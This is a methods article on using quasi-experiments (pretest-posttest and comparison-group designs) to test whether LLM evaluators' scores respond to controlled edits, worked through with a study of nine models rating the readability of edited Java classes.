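# Quasi-experiments for testing whether LLM evaluators respond to changes in what they judge

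## What a quasi-experiment is, and why LLM evaluators need one

A quasi-experiment is a study in which researchers deliberately change something and measure what follows, but do not randomly choose which people or things receive the change. The method developed in education and the social sciences, where a school can try a new reading course in one class but can seldom assign pupils to classes at random first. It also suits the study of large language models (LLMs) as evaluators. LLMs now grade essays, code, search results and one another's answers, and people who rely on those grades need to know whether the grades change when the work gets better or worse.

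An LLM evaluator, or judge, is a model that receives an item, such as an essay or a chatbot's answer, along with written instructions, and returns a score or a ranking. One prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the model to act as an impartial judge of an answer's helpfulness, lists considerations such as relevance and depth, and asks for a short explanation followed by a single number from 1 to 5 in square brackets. A small program, the parser, then extracts the number. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that affect the result: the exact model version, the chat template, the rubric (the written scoring criteria), the settings that govern how the model picks its words, the parser and the serving software. Together these make up the evaluator's configuration, and changing any of them creates a new configuration.

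LLM evaluators are attractive because they are fast and cheap. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to label the relevance of search results in Bing, a job that once needed trained human assessors.

### What agreement with people leaves open

Most researchers check an evaluator by having people score a fixed set of items and comparing their scores with the evaluator's. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tests whether LLMs can predict the next change a user will ask for. A human annotator judged 100 pairs of predicted and actual requests and agreed with the evaluator on 93. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .86, and the paper concludes that the evaluator is valid. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 100 outputs, for which human and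 LLM scores correlated at .884 for factuality and .861 for fluency.

These figures are good, and they show that the evaluator sorts this particular set much as people do. They don't show which feature of the items produces the scores. Suppose the better essays in a set are also the longer ones. An evaluator that responds only to length will then agree with human graders nearly as well as one that responds to the argument, and a larger sample of the same kind of essay won't distinguish the two. The difference appears only when longer essays no longer have better arguments, for instance when a student pads a weak draft or a developer tunes a system to raise its score.

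Averages can also hide an evaluator's errors. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems in which human and automatic scores ranked the systems identically, though agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric. They add that researchers usually test evaluators on systems that were strong when the test collection was built, so it is unclear how the evaluators will judge the next generation of systems. Usami and colleagues found that one evaluator configuration cleared their overall threshold on 485 benchmark items. Under a strict prompt, however, it chose the answer the benchmark labels as better on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

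A more direct test is to change the item and check whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 medical conversations, each with one pass-or-fail criterion written by clinicians. For each conversation, one model wrote a reply meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, evaluated both replies. Its verdict changed in the expected direction in 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. When the researchers kept the reply and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another.

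Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best evaluators of late 2026. Some of the failures may also be due to the model that wrote the replies, if a reply meant to violate the criterion actually met it. But the study measures responsiveness, which an agreement figure cannot do for a model of any size.

### One essay, scored before and after

Suppose a student's essay argues that a town should close its centre to cars. An evaluator scores how well the essay supports its claims, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gives it 80. This first score is the pretest. A researcher then deletes the traffic counts, the shops' sales figures and a quotation from the fire service, repairs the surrounding sentences and keeps every claim. This controlled edit is the intervention. The same evaluator, with the same prompt and settings, gives the edited essay 62, which is the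 posttest.

A fall of 18 points looks like a healthy response to missing evidence. But the edited essay is also a fifth shorter, and an evaluator with a taste for length would have marked it down as well. So the researcher goes back to the original and makes another version, cutting the same number of words from passages that merely repeat earlier points. It scores 66, a fall of 14. Scores of this kind, from items in which the feature of interest stays as it was, form the comparison group. Subtracting one change from the other gives

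(62 − 80) − (66 − 80) = −4.

Only four of the eighteen points belong to the loss of evidence as such; the other fourteen come with any cut of that size. (On a single essay, four points could easily be noise, which is why real studies use many items and score them repeatedly.)

The construct is the quality the researcher wants the score to measure, which here is how well an essay supports its claims. Nobody observes a construct directly, and an edit meant to change one quality can easily change others. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edits scientific sentences so that they claim more than their evidence supports. To limit other changes, it forbids altering any facts and keeps the length nearly constant.

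### Experiment, quasi-experiment, observation

The standard definitions come from the textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002). It defines an experiment as any study that deliberately introduces an intervention to observe its effects. In a randomized experiment, a chance process such as a coin toss determines whether each unit receives the intervention or an alternative. A quasi-experiment is an experiment without random assignment. An observational or correlational study introduces no intervention and records how existing variables are related.

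A researcher could use 200 student essays to test whether an LLM evaluator's scores depend on the evidence in an essay. Counting the pieces of evidence in each essay and correlating the counts with the scores would be an observational study. It would be a weak test, because students who bring more evidence probably write better sentences too. Tossing a coin for each essay to decide whether to remove its evidence would make the study a randomized experiment. Removing the evidence from one teacher's batch and leaving another teacher's batch alone would make it a quasi-experiment, and any difference between the two groups of students could also explain the result.

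Campbell and Stanley (1963) named the quasi-experiment in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. They argued that researchers should use these imperfect designs where better ones are not feasible. The obstacle is often mundane. For example, Sjøberg, Hannay and colleagues (2005), in *A Survey of Controlled Experiments in Software Engineering*, mention an experiment that used a company's existing training groups because reassigning people at random would have disrupted the training.

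Random assignment is easy to confuse with random selection. In random selection, chance decides which members of a defined population enter the study, so the result extends, within statistical limits, to the rest of that population. In random assignment, chance decides which units in the study receive the intervention. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the intervention. A researcher who draws fifty essays at random from a national examination and edits every one has used only random selection. If the researcher instead takes fifty essays from volunteers and tosses a coin to decide whether to edit each one, only the assignment is random. Studies that combine the two are rare, according to Shadish and colleagues, because they require so much money and control.

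### Two basic designs

Campbell and Stanley write O for an observation, meaning a measurement, and X for the intervention. Time runs from left to right, and each row is one group. The simplest before-and-after study, the one-group pretest-posttest design, is then

```
O1   X   O2
```

and its estimate of the effect is O2 − O1. The weakness lies in whatever else happened between the two measurements. In one classroom study from 1940, students were reading Nazi propaganda when France fell, and the news explains their change of attitude at least as well as the reading does. People also grow older or more tired, do better on a test the second time they take it, and face graders whose standards drift.

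The design with a nonequivalent comparison group adds a second row:

```
O1   X   O2
- - - - - - -
O3        O4
```

The dashed line means that the groups were not randomly assigned. The estimate becomes (O2 − O1) − (O4 − O3), the same subtraction as in the essay example. Any influence that affects both groups equally cancels out, so outside events, the passage of time, practice with the test and drifting standards can explain the estimate only if they affected the groups differently.

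Campbell and Stanley discuss a study that shows why this proviso matters. At the naval academy in Annapolis, a class that took a psychology course rose from 43.26 to 51.42 on a measure of social confidence, while a class that did not take it rose from 55.82 to 56.78. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives an estimated effect of 7.20 points. But the comparison class began more than twelve points ahead. Students may gain confidence at a certain stage whether or not they study psychology, and the comparison class may already have passed that stage. Subtraction cannot remove a change that only one group was due to undergo.

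In studies of evaluators, the comparison in the lower row often receives an edit too. The essay that kept its evidence was also shortened, so the subtraction removed the effect of losing words along with any changes over time.

### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists group the ways such a study can go wrong under four kinds of validity. Internal validity concerns whether the intervention, and nothing else, caused the change in this study. Construct validity concerns whether researchers' labels are accurate, such as whether the edit altered the evidence and whether the score measures support for claims. External validity concerns how far the effect would hold for other items, edits, evaluators and settings. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data, given their noise and limited number, justify the claim that scores changed with the intervention, and by how much.

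### Each item as its own control

Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened to a unit and what would have happened to the same unit, at the same time, without the intervention. With people, nobody can observe what would have happened. Their example is phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder that causes brain damage unless an infant starts a special diet early. The same infant cannot both follow the diet and not follow it, so researchers compare different infants, or one infant at different ages, and neither comparison is exact. Random assignment is highly regarded as a remedy because it creates groups that are similar on average.

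With an LLM evaluator, a researcher can come close to observing how the same judge would score both versions of an essay. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes LLMs as stateless, meaning that they keep no memory between calls. A teacher who has read an essay with traffic counts in it can't forget them before grading the version without them. An LLM evaluator can score the two versions in separate calls, and neither call affects the other. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that because the input literally causes the output, a researcher can find out what a different input would have produced by running the model on it, several times if the outputs vary.

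In symbols, let Yᵢ(0) be the score of item i in its original form and Yᵢ(1) its score after the edit. The effect of the edit on that item is

τᵢ = E[Yᵢ(1)] − E[Yᵢ(0)],

where E stands for the average over repeated calls. A study of human patients observes only one of the two terms for each patient. A study of an evaluator can estimate both for every item, and whatever the two versions share, such as the topic, the author's style and the difficulty of the question, is the same on both sides of the subtraction. The usual reason for random assignment, which is to make different units comparable, largely falls away, because the units are no longer different.

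This depends on the calls actually being separate. Usami and colleagues point out that even stateless calls at temperature zero, where a model always takes its most probable next word, support a causal reading only if the serving system stays stable and the calls do not interfere with one another. A provider may update a model between the pretest and the posttest. A chat session that still contains the first verdict is not stateless, and neither is a product with a memory feature. Where researchers control these things, the one-group design comes close to a case that Campbell and Stanley explicitly accepted. They wrote that isolation in many physics laboratories is so nearly complete that a simple before-and-after comparison is enough.

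Even with perfect isolation, the researcher would still need the comparison group. Isolation guards against outside events between the two scores, but the researcher's own edit can still change two things at once. Removing the evidence from the essay also shortened it by a fifth, and controlling the server would not have revealed that length accounted for most of the fall in score.

The items, edits and models are also still not chosen at random. The researcher decides which essays to use, what counts as evidence and how to remove it, and tests whichever models are available. The study of nine models and twelve Java classes in the next section is an example. Selecting items at random would help if a list of the relevant population exists, but it is hard to say what such a list would contain for edits or evaluators.

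Campbell and Stanley describe an experiment with the same profile, in which the psychologist Adolf Jost compared massed with spaced practice in 1895 and 1896. One man, Professor G. E. Müller, learned all 80 lists of nonsense syllables, 40 by each method. Campbell and Stanley judged the comparison internally valid, provided the lists were equivalent, but limited its findings to Professor Müller's psychology in those two years and to similar memory materials. A careful study of one evaluator configuration supports a similarly narrow conclusion.

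## A complete example: nine models score twelve Java classes

Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, tested nine LLM evaluators by editing the twelve Java classes they scored. A class is a unit of a Java program, usually one file, that groups data with the operations on that data. Each model scored the readability of every class in its original form and after each of three edits. It scored each version ten times, so the nine models produced 4,320 scores in total.

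*Evaluating Source Code Quality with Large Languagem Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, took the more usual approach. It compared scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with those of a conventional code checker on 1,641 Java classes. Like any agreement figure, that comparison doesn't show which features of the code produce the scores. In the later study, the researchers used far fewer classes but controlled what changed in them.

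### The models, the classes and the prompt

The researchers chose the models from a public ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests LLMs. They took the four best on quality and the four fastest, leaving out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 entered the ranking during the study and became the ninth. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. It is unclear whether the Haiku model was 3.5 or the older Claude 3, because some of the tables call it "3-Haiku" and the release date given for it, 13 March 2024, is that of Claude 3 Haiku.

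All twelve classes came from OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java's standard toolkit. Two, *Month* and *DoubleSummaryStatistics*, belong to the standard library. Comments, which are notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores when it runs the program, make up more than 60% of each. The other ten are demonstration programs with 5.7% to 38.2% comments. Together the classes have 4,051 lines. The researchers kept the sample small because they made the edits by hand.

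The researchers told each model in the prompt that it was a senior software engineer with deep knowledge of Java, reviewing code for a due-diligence process. They asked for a readability score from 0 to 100, followed by an explanation of at most 450 characters. They used the same prompt throughout and sent all calls to a given model within a short interval on one day, in case the provider altered the model. The scores for the original code are the pretest, and each edited version has its own posttest.

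### Three edits

The first edit removed all comments except lines of disabled code. The second replaced the names of variables and methods (named blocks of instructions) with the names of vegetables and spices, such as potato and rosemary. Simões and Venson wanted this edit to be as drastic as deleting every comment. They kept class names and the names of methods that have to match a name elsewhere in the program. Neither edit changes what the program does when it runs.

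The third edit fixed code smells, which are patterns that are not errors but tend to make code harder to maintain. Each edit started from the original file, so the effects did not accumulate. The researchers expected scores to fall after the first two edits and rise after the third.

Deleting comments also made the files about a third shorter overall, and *Month* went from 526 lines to 177. An evaluator that favours short files could have raised its score for the shorter length and lowered it for the missing comments. There was no fifth version that lost the same number of lines but kept its comments, to separate the two effects.

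### Two tools for comparison

Two conventional tools examined the same files. SonarQube checks code against a long list of rules, counts the code smells and gives a maintainability grade. It found 90 smells in nine of the original classes and none in the other three, and it graded all twelve A. The researchers expected the renaming to leave its output unchanged because its rules do not cover what a name means, and none of its indicators changed.

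The other tool is a readability classifier by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues, trained on code that people had rated. It combines measures of layout and structure with measures of the words in the code. The word measures include how much the words in comments overlap with those in the surrounding code, whether names consist of full dictionary words, and how much vocabulary different blocks of the code share. The classifier outputs a score from 0 to 1, which the study reports out of 100. Simões and Venson used it as their ground truth, but acknowledged evidence that it is sometimes unreliable and does not fully capture readability as people perceive it.

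Both tools also read the edited files, so they show how another instrument responds to an edit, but not how the scores would have changed without one.

### Names and comments

The published tables give the percentage change in each model's average score for each class. Averaging over the twelve classes produces the following figures.

| Evaluator | Comments removed | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
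| GPT-4o | −0.8% | −12.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6% | −10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | −0.5% | −32.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.4% | −34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.6% | −33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3% | −11.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.1% | −54.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −4.5% | −15.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.6% | −29.9% |
| Scalabrino's classifier | −13.5% | −2.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell for all twelve classes after renaming, with falls ranging from 20.0% for *SampleTreeModel* to 77.8% for *DoubleSummaryStatistics*. The falls total 651.0, so the mean fall is 651.0 / 12 = 54.25. The classifier's scores fell for nine classes and rose slightly for three, for a total change of −31.49 and a mean of −2.62. After comment removal, the total changes are −49.2 for Claude and −161.62 for the classifier, with means of −4.1 and −13.47.

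Claude's scores fell about thirteen times as much after the renaming as after the loss of comments, while the classifier's fell about five times as much after the loss of comments as after the renaming. Nobody knows whether ten points from an LLM mean the same as ten points from the classifier, but this reversal doesn't depend on that. If Claude merely used a wider range of scores, its scores would have fallen further than the classifier's after both edits. Instead, the scores of all nine models fell by more than the classifier's after the renaming and by less after comment removal. The LLMs therefore respond to different features of the code than the classifier does, rather than producing a stretched or noisy copy of its scores.

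Simões and Venson trace much of the difference to the way the classifier works. Potato is a dictionary word, so it passes the check for dictionary words. Vegetable names recur throughout the file, so the blocks share a vocabulary and the code looks coherent. The renaming lowers only the overlap between comments and code, whereas removing the comments leaves that measure with nothing to compare. The classifier therefore responded little to the renaming partly because of the kind of names the researchers picked.

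After renaming, 96 of the LLMs' 108 averages (nine models times twelve classes) fell, twelve stayed the same and none rose. Eight of the twelve unchanged averages belong to two classes, *SampleTree* and *SampleTreeModel*. *SampleTreeModel* is the shortest file, at 48 lines.

Removing comments lowered 40 of the 108 average scores, raised nine and left 59 unchanged. (The paper's text gives 38 falls, but its table shows 40.) Some of the rises were large, including 15.4% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.3% from the larger Llama, both for *Wonderland*. *Month* lost two thirds of its lines and all its documentation, but seven of the nine models gave it the same score as before. Simões and Venson suggest that the models may work out what code does from the code itself, with little need for comments. Another possibility is that the models recognised *Month*, which is part of Java's standard library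 and probably appeared many times in their training data. A model that recognises a class doesn't need its documentation either, but it might respond quite differently to unfamiliar code.

### Fixing code smells, and three files that stayed the same

The third edit cut the number of code smells SonarQube counted from 90 to 12. The researchers had expected higher scores, but 78 of the 108 average scores did not change, 16 rose and 14 fell. The classifier's scores rose for four classes, fell for four and did not change for the other four. Simões and Venson conclude that fixing code smells does not guarantee more readable code.

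Three of the twelve classes had no code smells to fix, so the researchers left them unchanged. The models scored them again anyway, which made them a small, unplanned control group. Any change in their scores must come from something other than the edit. Seven of their 27 average scores changed (26%), compared with 23 of 81 (28%) for the nine edited classes. Measured by how often scores changed, fixing code smells had hardly more effect than doing nothing. The two largest changes, 33% and 36%, were both in the small Llama model's scores for edited files.

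Two of those seven changes are odd. GPT-4o mini scored the untouched *SampleTreeModel* 11.8% lower the second time, consistent with a drop from 85 to 75, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the untouched *DoubleSummaryStatistics* 5.6% higher. In both cases, all ten runs within each batch gave the same score. Cached answers, a change at the provider, or a small unrecorded difference between the files could have caused this. Whatever the cause, ten identical scores did not guarantee the same score in the next batch.

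The untouched files also help in judging the other two edits. The most common value in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's column after comment removal is a fall of 11.8%, which is no larger than a change that occurred with no edit, so a single fall of that size is weak evidence that comments matter to these models. The stronger evidence is that scores fell 40 times and rose nine times after comment removal, while the untouched files show three falls and four rises. The response to renaming is not open to the same doubt.

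### The reasons the models gave

Each score came with a short explanation. Two researchers read a sample of the explanations, agreed on a list of recurring themes and wrote keyword patterns to count those themes in the full set.

| Theme | Original | Comments removed | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor names | 4 | 2 | 890 |
| Good names | 346 | 457 | 111 |
| Poor readability | 105 | 99 | 561 |
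| Good readability | 1,068 | 933 | 438 |
| Good documentation | 287 | 32 | 161 |
| Lack of documentation | 17 | 64 | 31 |
| Good code structure | 1,030 | 983 | 599 |

Complaints about names rose from 4 to 890 after the names were replaced with vegetables. Complaints about missing documentation rose only from 17 to 64 after all comments were removed, and mentions of poor readability did not rise. The explanations therefore follow the same pattern as the scores, which makes it unlikely that the scores fell after renaming because of a side effect of the edit, such as a change in file length.

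The explanations are weaker evidence about how a model arrived at its score. An LLM generates text in order, and the prompt required the score before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the score. Praise for code structure also fell by 42% after the renaming, though the structure had not changed. The bad names may have lowered the models' assessment of everything else, or complaints about the names may have left less room for other comments within the 450-character limit. The second possibility fits another result in the table, where praise for names rose from 346 to 457 after the comments were removed, although the names had not changed.

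### Variation between runs

Simões and Venson had each model score each version of each class ten times, because LLMs can give different scores to the same file. Nine models, twelve classes and four versions make 432 combinations. In 385 of them, all ten scores were identical, and in the other 47 (10.9%), the scores varied. Of those 47, seven were for the original code, twelve for the code without comments, sixteen for the renamed code and twelve for the code with its smells fixed. Gemini 2.0 Pro accounted for 18 of the 47, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for none. In 31 of the 47, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ten scores spread, was at most 5% of the average.

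The abstract gives the variation as 9.37% to 14.58%, depending on the version. Those percentages correspond to 9 and 14 out of 96, and 96 would be the number of combinations per version with eight models. The percentages probably date from before the study included DeepSeek V3.

Scoring each file ten times helped the researchers recognise small changes as noise. For instance, seven of Gemini 2.0 Pro's nine changes after comment removal were not statistically significant. But repeated scores for a file only provide evidence about that file, and the findings are based on twelve files.

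### Agreement that a constant answer would reach

Besides the changes in scores, Simões and Venson report how well each model agreed with the classifier. To measure this, they labeled every score as readable (above 60), unreadable (below 41.6) or neutral (in between). They took these boundaries from earlier research on the range in which the classifier is unreliable, and applied them to the LLMs' scores as well.

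For the original code, all nine models always agreed with the classifier. After comments were removed, all nine had a precision of 69.44%, a recall of 83.33% and an F1 score of 75.76%. It would be surprising for nine models from five developers to make the same number of each kind of mistake unless they were all doing something very simple.

Precision for a label is the share of the classes the model gives that label that the classifier labels the same way. Recall is the share of the classes the classifier gives that label that the model labels the same way. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With several labels, one can calculate each measure for every label and then average the results, weighting each label by the number of classes that have it.

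After comment removal the classifier labelled ten classes readable and two neutral. Now take a rule that ignores the code and always answers "readable". For that label its precision is 10/12, because ten of its twelve answers are right. Its recall is 10/10 and its F1 is 0.9091. For the neutral label, which it never uses, all three measures are zero. The weighted averages are

```
precision  =  10/12 × 10/12   =  69.44%
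recall     =  10/12 × 1       =  83.33%
F1         =  10/12 × 0.9091  =  75.76%
```

These figures match the published ones exactly. Every model labelled every class readable, as the paper notes, so the figures describe the classifier's labels and cannot show how the models differ.

Under renaming, the classifier labelled eleven classes readable and one, *HelloWorld*, neutral. (One sentence in the paper says two, but the published scores and a later sentence both give one.) The constant rule now gets

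```
precision  =  11/12 × 11/12   =  84.03%
recall     =  11/12 × 1       =  91.67%
F1         =  11/12 × 0.9565  =  87.68%
```

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the small Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku have exactly these values. With these labels, no other set of answers produces that combination of precision and recall, so the four models must have labelled all twelve vegetable-filled classes readable. Labelling every class readable also explains the perfect agreement on the original code and on the code with its smells fixed, because the classifier labelled all twelve classes readable in both versions. Of the study's 36 sets of agreement figures, 31 match what the constant rule would get.

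The five exceptions are the models that responded most to the renaming, and the more their scores fell, the worse their agreement looks. DeepSeek V3's scores fell by an average of 30% and Gemini 2.0 Pro's by 32%, and both models have a recall of 66.67%. The large Llama's scores fell by 33%, and its recall is 58.33%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores fell by 34%, and its recall is 41.67%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell by 54%, and it agreed with the classifier on two of the twelve classes, a recall of 16.67%. Anyone who chose an evaluator by recall would choose one of the four models that responded least.

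### What the thresholds concealed

The answers stayed constant partly because of the labels. After comments were removed, the models' average scores changed in 49 of 108 cases, but no label changed. The small Llama lowered its score for *DynamicTreeNode* by 34.8%, and the class was still labeled readable.

A label changes only when a score crosses a boundary, which depends as much on the starting score as on the size of the fall, so the result can be arbitrary. *SampleTreeModel* kept its label when removing its comments lowered its classifier score by almost 20 points, from 89.1 to 69.4, while *HelloWorld* lost its label when renaming lowered its score by about eight, from 64.4 to 56. *ElementTreePanel* scored 59.7 without its comments and was labelled neutral. If it had scored half a point more, the classifier would have labelled eleven classes readable instead of ten, and the agreement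 figures of all nine models would have risen with no change in the models' answers.

Thresholds make sense when a decision depends on them, such as when a company rejects code that scores below 60, but they discard most of the evidence about whether an evaluator responds to an edit. This problem was worse here because all twelve classes started well inside the readable range, so a score could fall considerably without crossing the threshold.

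### Newer models

*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) is the closest follow-up. Its main purpose is to introduce a new readability model, so it is not a direct replication, but it includes a larger test of the same kind. Wang and Barr took 100 Java classes from four well-maintained open-source projects and applied 13 edits meant to make the code less readable, each to a fresh copy of the original. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every version three times on a scale from 0 to 20, and Scalabrino's classifier also scored every version. Three of the edits changed names, by shortening them, garbling them or replacing them with unrelated words of similar length. The table gives the share of edited classes that scored lower than their originals.

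| Edit | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Scalabrino's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names changed | 99.0% | 98.6% | 23.7% |
| Comments removed | 91.1% | 80.0% | 84.1% |

The finding about names holds up well with other code, another prompt and models from 2026. It also does not depend on the new names being vegetables, since the classifier's score seldom fell even though some of the names were abbreviations or gibberish.

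Removing comments lowered only 37% of the LLMs' average scores in the 2025 study, but the newer models lowered their scores in 80% to 91% of cases. Newer models may respond to comments more consistently, or comments may matter more in the large production classes that Wang and Barr used than in short demonstration programs. The percentages count even slight drops, so they do not show how large the response was. And because all 13 edits were supposed to lower the score, an evaluator that marked down every altered file would have achieved 100%.

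### No programmer rated the edited code

Simões and Venson found that, for these nine models, this prompt and these twelve files, scores fell, often steeply, when names lost their meaning, but changed only slightly, and in both directions, when comments were removed. The results do not show whether either response was right. The researchers say they did not test whether their edits made the code more or less readable, beyond comparing the results with the two tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall of 54% may be too large, and GPT-4o's 12% may be far too small. The classifier is not a reliable standard for judging these falls, since its output barely changed after an edit that most programmers would almost certainly dislike.

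Other studies have compared LLM scores with human ratings of unedited code. *From Metrics to Models* (2026) reports 1.4 million evaluations that ten LLMs made of 656 pieces of code. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java and practically zero for Python and for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. The newer models do better. On six sets of code that people had rated, Wang and Barr found an average correlation of 0.537 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.494 for Scalabrino's classifier. But the correlation for GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that marked down 99% of the classes with altered names, ranged from 0.206 on one set to 0.759 on another.

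Wang and Barr's explanation is that garbled names and similar damage are easy to notice, whereas ranking ordinary programs requires weighing much subtler flaws. In one of their examples, 121 people gave a three-statement piece of code an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, but GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20. The model's explanation mentioned a one-letter variable name, unexplained numbers and a long final line. These are plausible reasons for the low human rating, but the model's score hardly reflected them.

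Before asking programmers about the edited classes, a researcher would have to decide what to ask. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies in which people worked with different ways of writing the same code. Forty-five measured whether participants got something right, such as predicting a program's output, answering questions about it or recalling part of it. Thirty asked for opinions, nine of them for nothing else, and 27 measured time. These measures can disagree. A programmer given the vegetable version of *Month* might predict its output as accurately as before but take twice as long and rate the code as much less readable. An ideal evaluator's score should then stay the same if readability means getting the answer right, but fall sharply if it means the reader's opinion.

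## Arranging evaluators, items and conditions in blocks

Each of the nine models in the Java study scored every version of every class, a layout Simões and Venson call a "blocked subject-object" study. A block is a set of measurements that share something the researcher is not studying, such as one grader's severity or one essay's quality. Comparing scores within a block keeps differences between graders or between essays out of the result. In *Basics of Software Engineering Experimentation*, Juristo and Moreno present block designs as the way to avoid "variations of no interest to the experiment".

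### Where the name comes from

The name adapts an older one. *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, by Basili, Selby and Hutchens (technical report 1985, journal publication 1986), sorted studies by how many teams and projects they covered. A team could be one programmer, and a project could be one small program.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Single project | Multi-project variation |
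| Several teams | Replicated project | Blocked subject-project |

In their main example of a blocked subject-project study, 74 testers, ranging from students to professionals, used three testing methods to look for faults in four small programs.

A textbook with the same title, by Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, first appeared in 2000. *Model-driven system development* (España, Condori and colleagues, 2011) cites that edition when describing its experiment as "a blocked subject-object study", so "object" had replaced "project" by then. The subjects were students, and the objects were three problems that each student had to solve.

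Software engineers normally use "subjects" for the people who apply a method or tool and "objects" for the things they apply it to, as Pfleeger (1995) does in *Experimental Design and Analysis in Software Engineering*. Simões and Venson reverse the terms, calling the LLMs objects and the Java classes subjects. This makes some sense, since the LLMs are what they study and the classes undergo the treatment, as patients do in a medical trial. But readers used to the textbook definitions are likely to misread their paper. Calling whatever gives the score the "evaluator" and whatever receives it the "item" avoids this confusion.

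### A small grid

Suppose two evaluators score three essays on how well each essay supports its claims. A researcher then removes the evidence from each essay, and both evaluators score the edited versions. The numbers below are invented, and each is an average over many calls.

| Evaluator and version | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 90 | 78 | 60 | 76 |
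| A, evidence removed | 78 | 68 | 52 | 66 |
| **A, change** | −12 | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| B, original | 70 | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| B, evidence removed | 69 | 52 | 38 | 53 |
| **B, change** | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

B is much stricter than A, and both rate Essay 1 far above Essay 3. Neither difference affects the rows of changes, because each change compares an evaluator with itself on the same essay.

Without blocks, these differences could outweigh the effect. If A had scored only the original of Essay 3 and the edited version of Essay 1, removing the evidence would seem to raise the score by 18 points, from 60 to 78. If A had scored only edited essays and B only originals, removing the evidence would seem to raise the average by 11 points, from 55 to 66.

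Blocking also makes the estimate more precise. Treat A's six scores as if they came from six unrelated essays. The variance, a measure of spread, is 228 for the originals and 172 for the edited versions. The variance of the three changes is only 4. The standard error, which indicates how far chance is likely to throw off an estimate, is then

```
six unrelated essays:       √(228/3 + 172/3)  =  11.5
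three essays, each twice:   √(4/3)            =   1.15
```

A fall of 10 points would be lost in the noise in the first case and is plain in the second.

Both evaluators scored the best original 30 points above the worst, so B's smaller fall doesn't come from using a narrower part of the scale. If B had separated them by only six points, its two-point fall would have been proportionally as large as A's ten-point fall.

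### The model behind the grid

Statisticians describe such a grid by splitting each score into parts that add up. For evaluator *i*, item *j*, condition *k* (original or edited) and run *r*:

```
Y_ijkr = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_k + (αβ)_ij + (αγ)_ik + (βγ)_jk + (αβγ)_ijk + ε_ijkr
```

The parts with two or three letters in brackets are interactions, which contain whatever is specific to a particular combination. The last column below breaks down A's score of 78 for the edited Essay 1.

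| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall mean of the grid | 62.5 |
| α | The evaluator's general generosity or severity | +8.5 |
| β | The item's general standing with these evaluators | +14.25 |
| γ | The condition's average effect on scores | −3 |
| αβ | This evaluator's particular liking for this item | −1.25 |
| αγ | How this evaluator's reaction to the condition differs from the average | −2 |
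| βγ | How the condition's effect on this item differs from the average | −0.25 |
| αβγ | Whatever else is peculiar to this evaluator, item and condition | −0.75 |
| ε | Run error, the variation between identical calls | about 0 |

Subtracting the original's score from the edited version's removes μ, α, β and αβ, which are the same on both sides. Averaging over the items then cancels the parts peculiar to single items, because these sum to zero across the grid. Apart from run error, the following remains for each evaluator:

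```
change_i = (γ_edited − γ_original) + ((αγ)_i,edited − (αγ)_i,original)

A:  −6 − 4  =  −10
B:  −6 + 4  =   −2
```

An evaluator's response is therefore the sum of the condition's effect and that evaluator's interaction with the condition. The condition's effect alone, −6, is three times B's response. The interaction alone shows only that the evaluators differ. It would be zero if both responded strongly and equally, and also if neither responded at all.

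The other two interactions with the condition help explain uneven results. The βγ term covers edits that may alter some items more than others. For example, replacing every name in a file changes little if the file contains few names. If one model recognises a particular file from its training data and so ignores the missing comments, the effect belongs to αβγ.

Estimating run error requires repeated calls. Pfleeger defines experimental error as the failure of two identically treated units to give identical results, as when a programmer takes longer to find the same faults today than yesterday. With one call per cell, a researcher can't tell run error from the three-way interaction between evaluator, item and condition. Ten calls per cell separate the two, but Pfleeger distinguishes repeated measurements of one unit from replication, which repeats the experiment itself.

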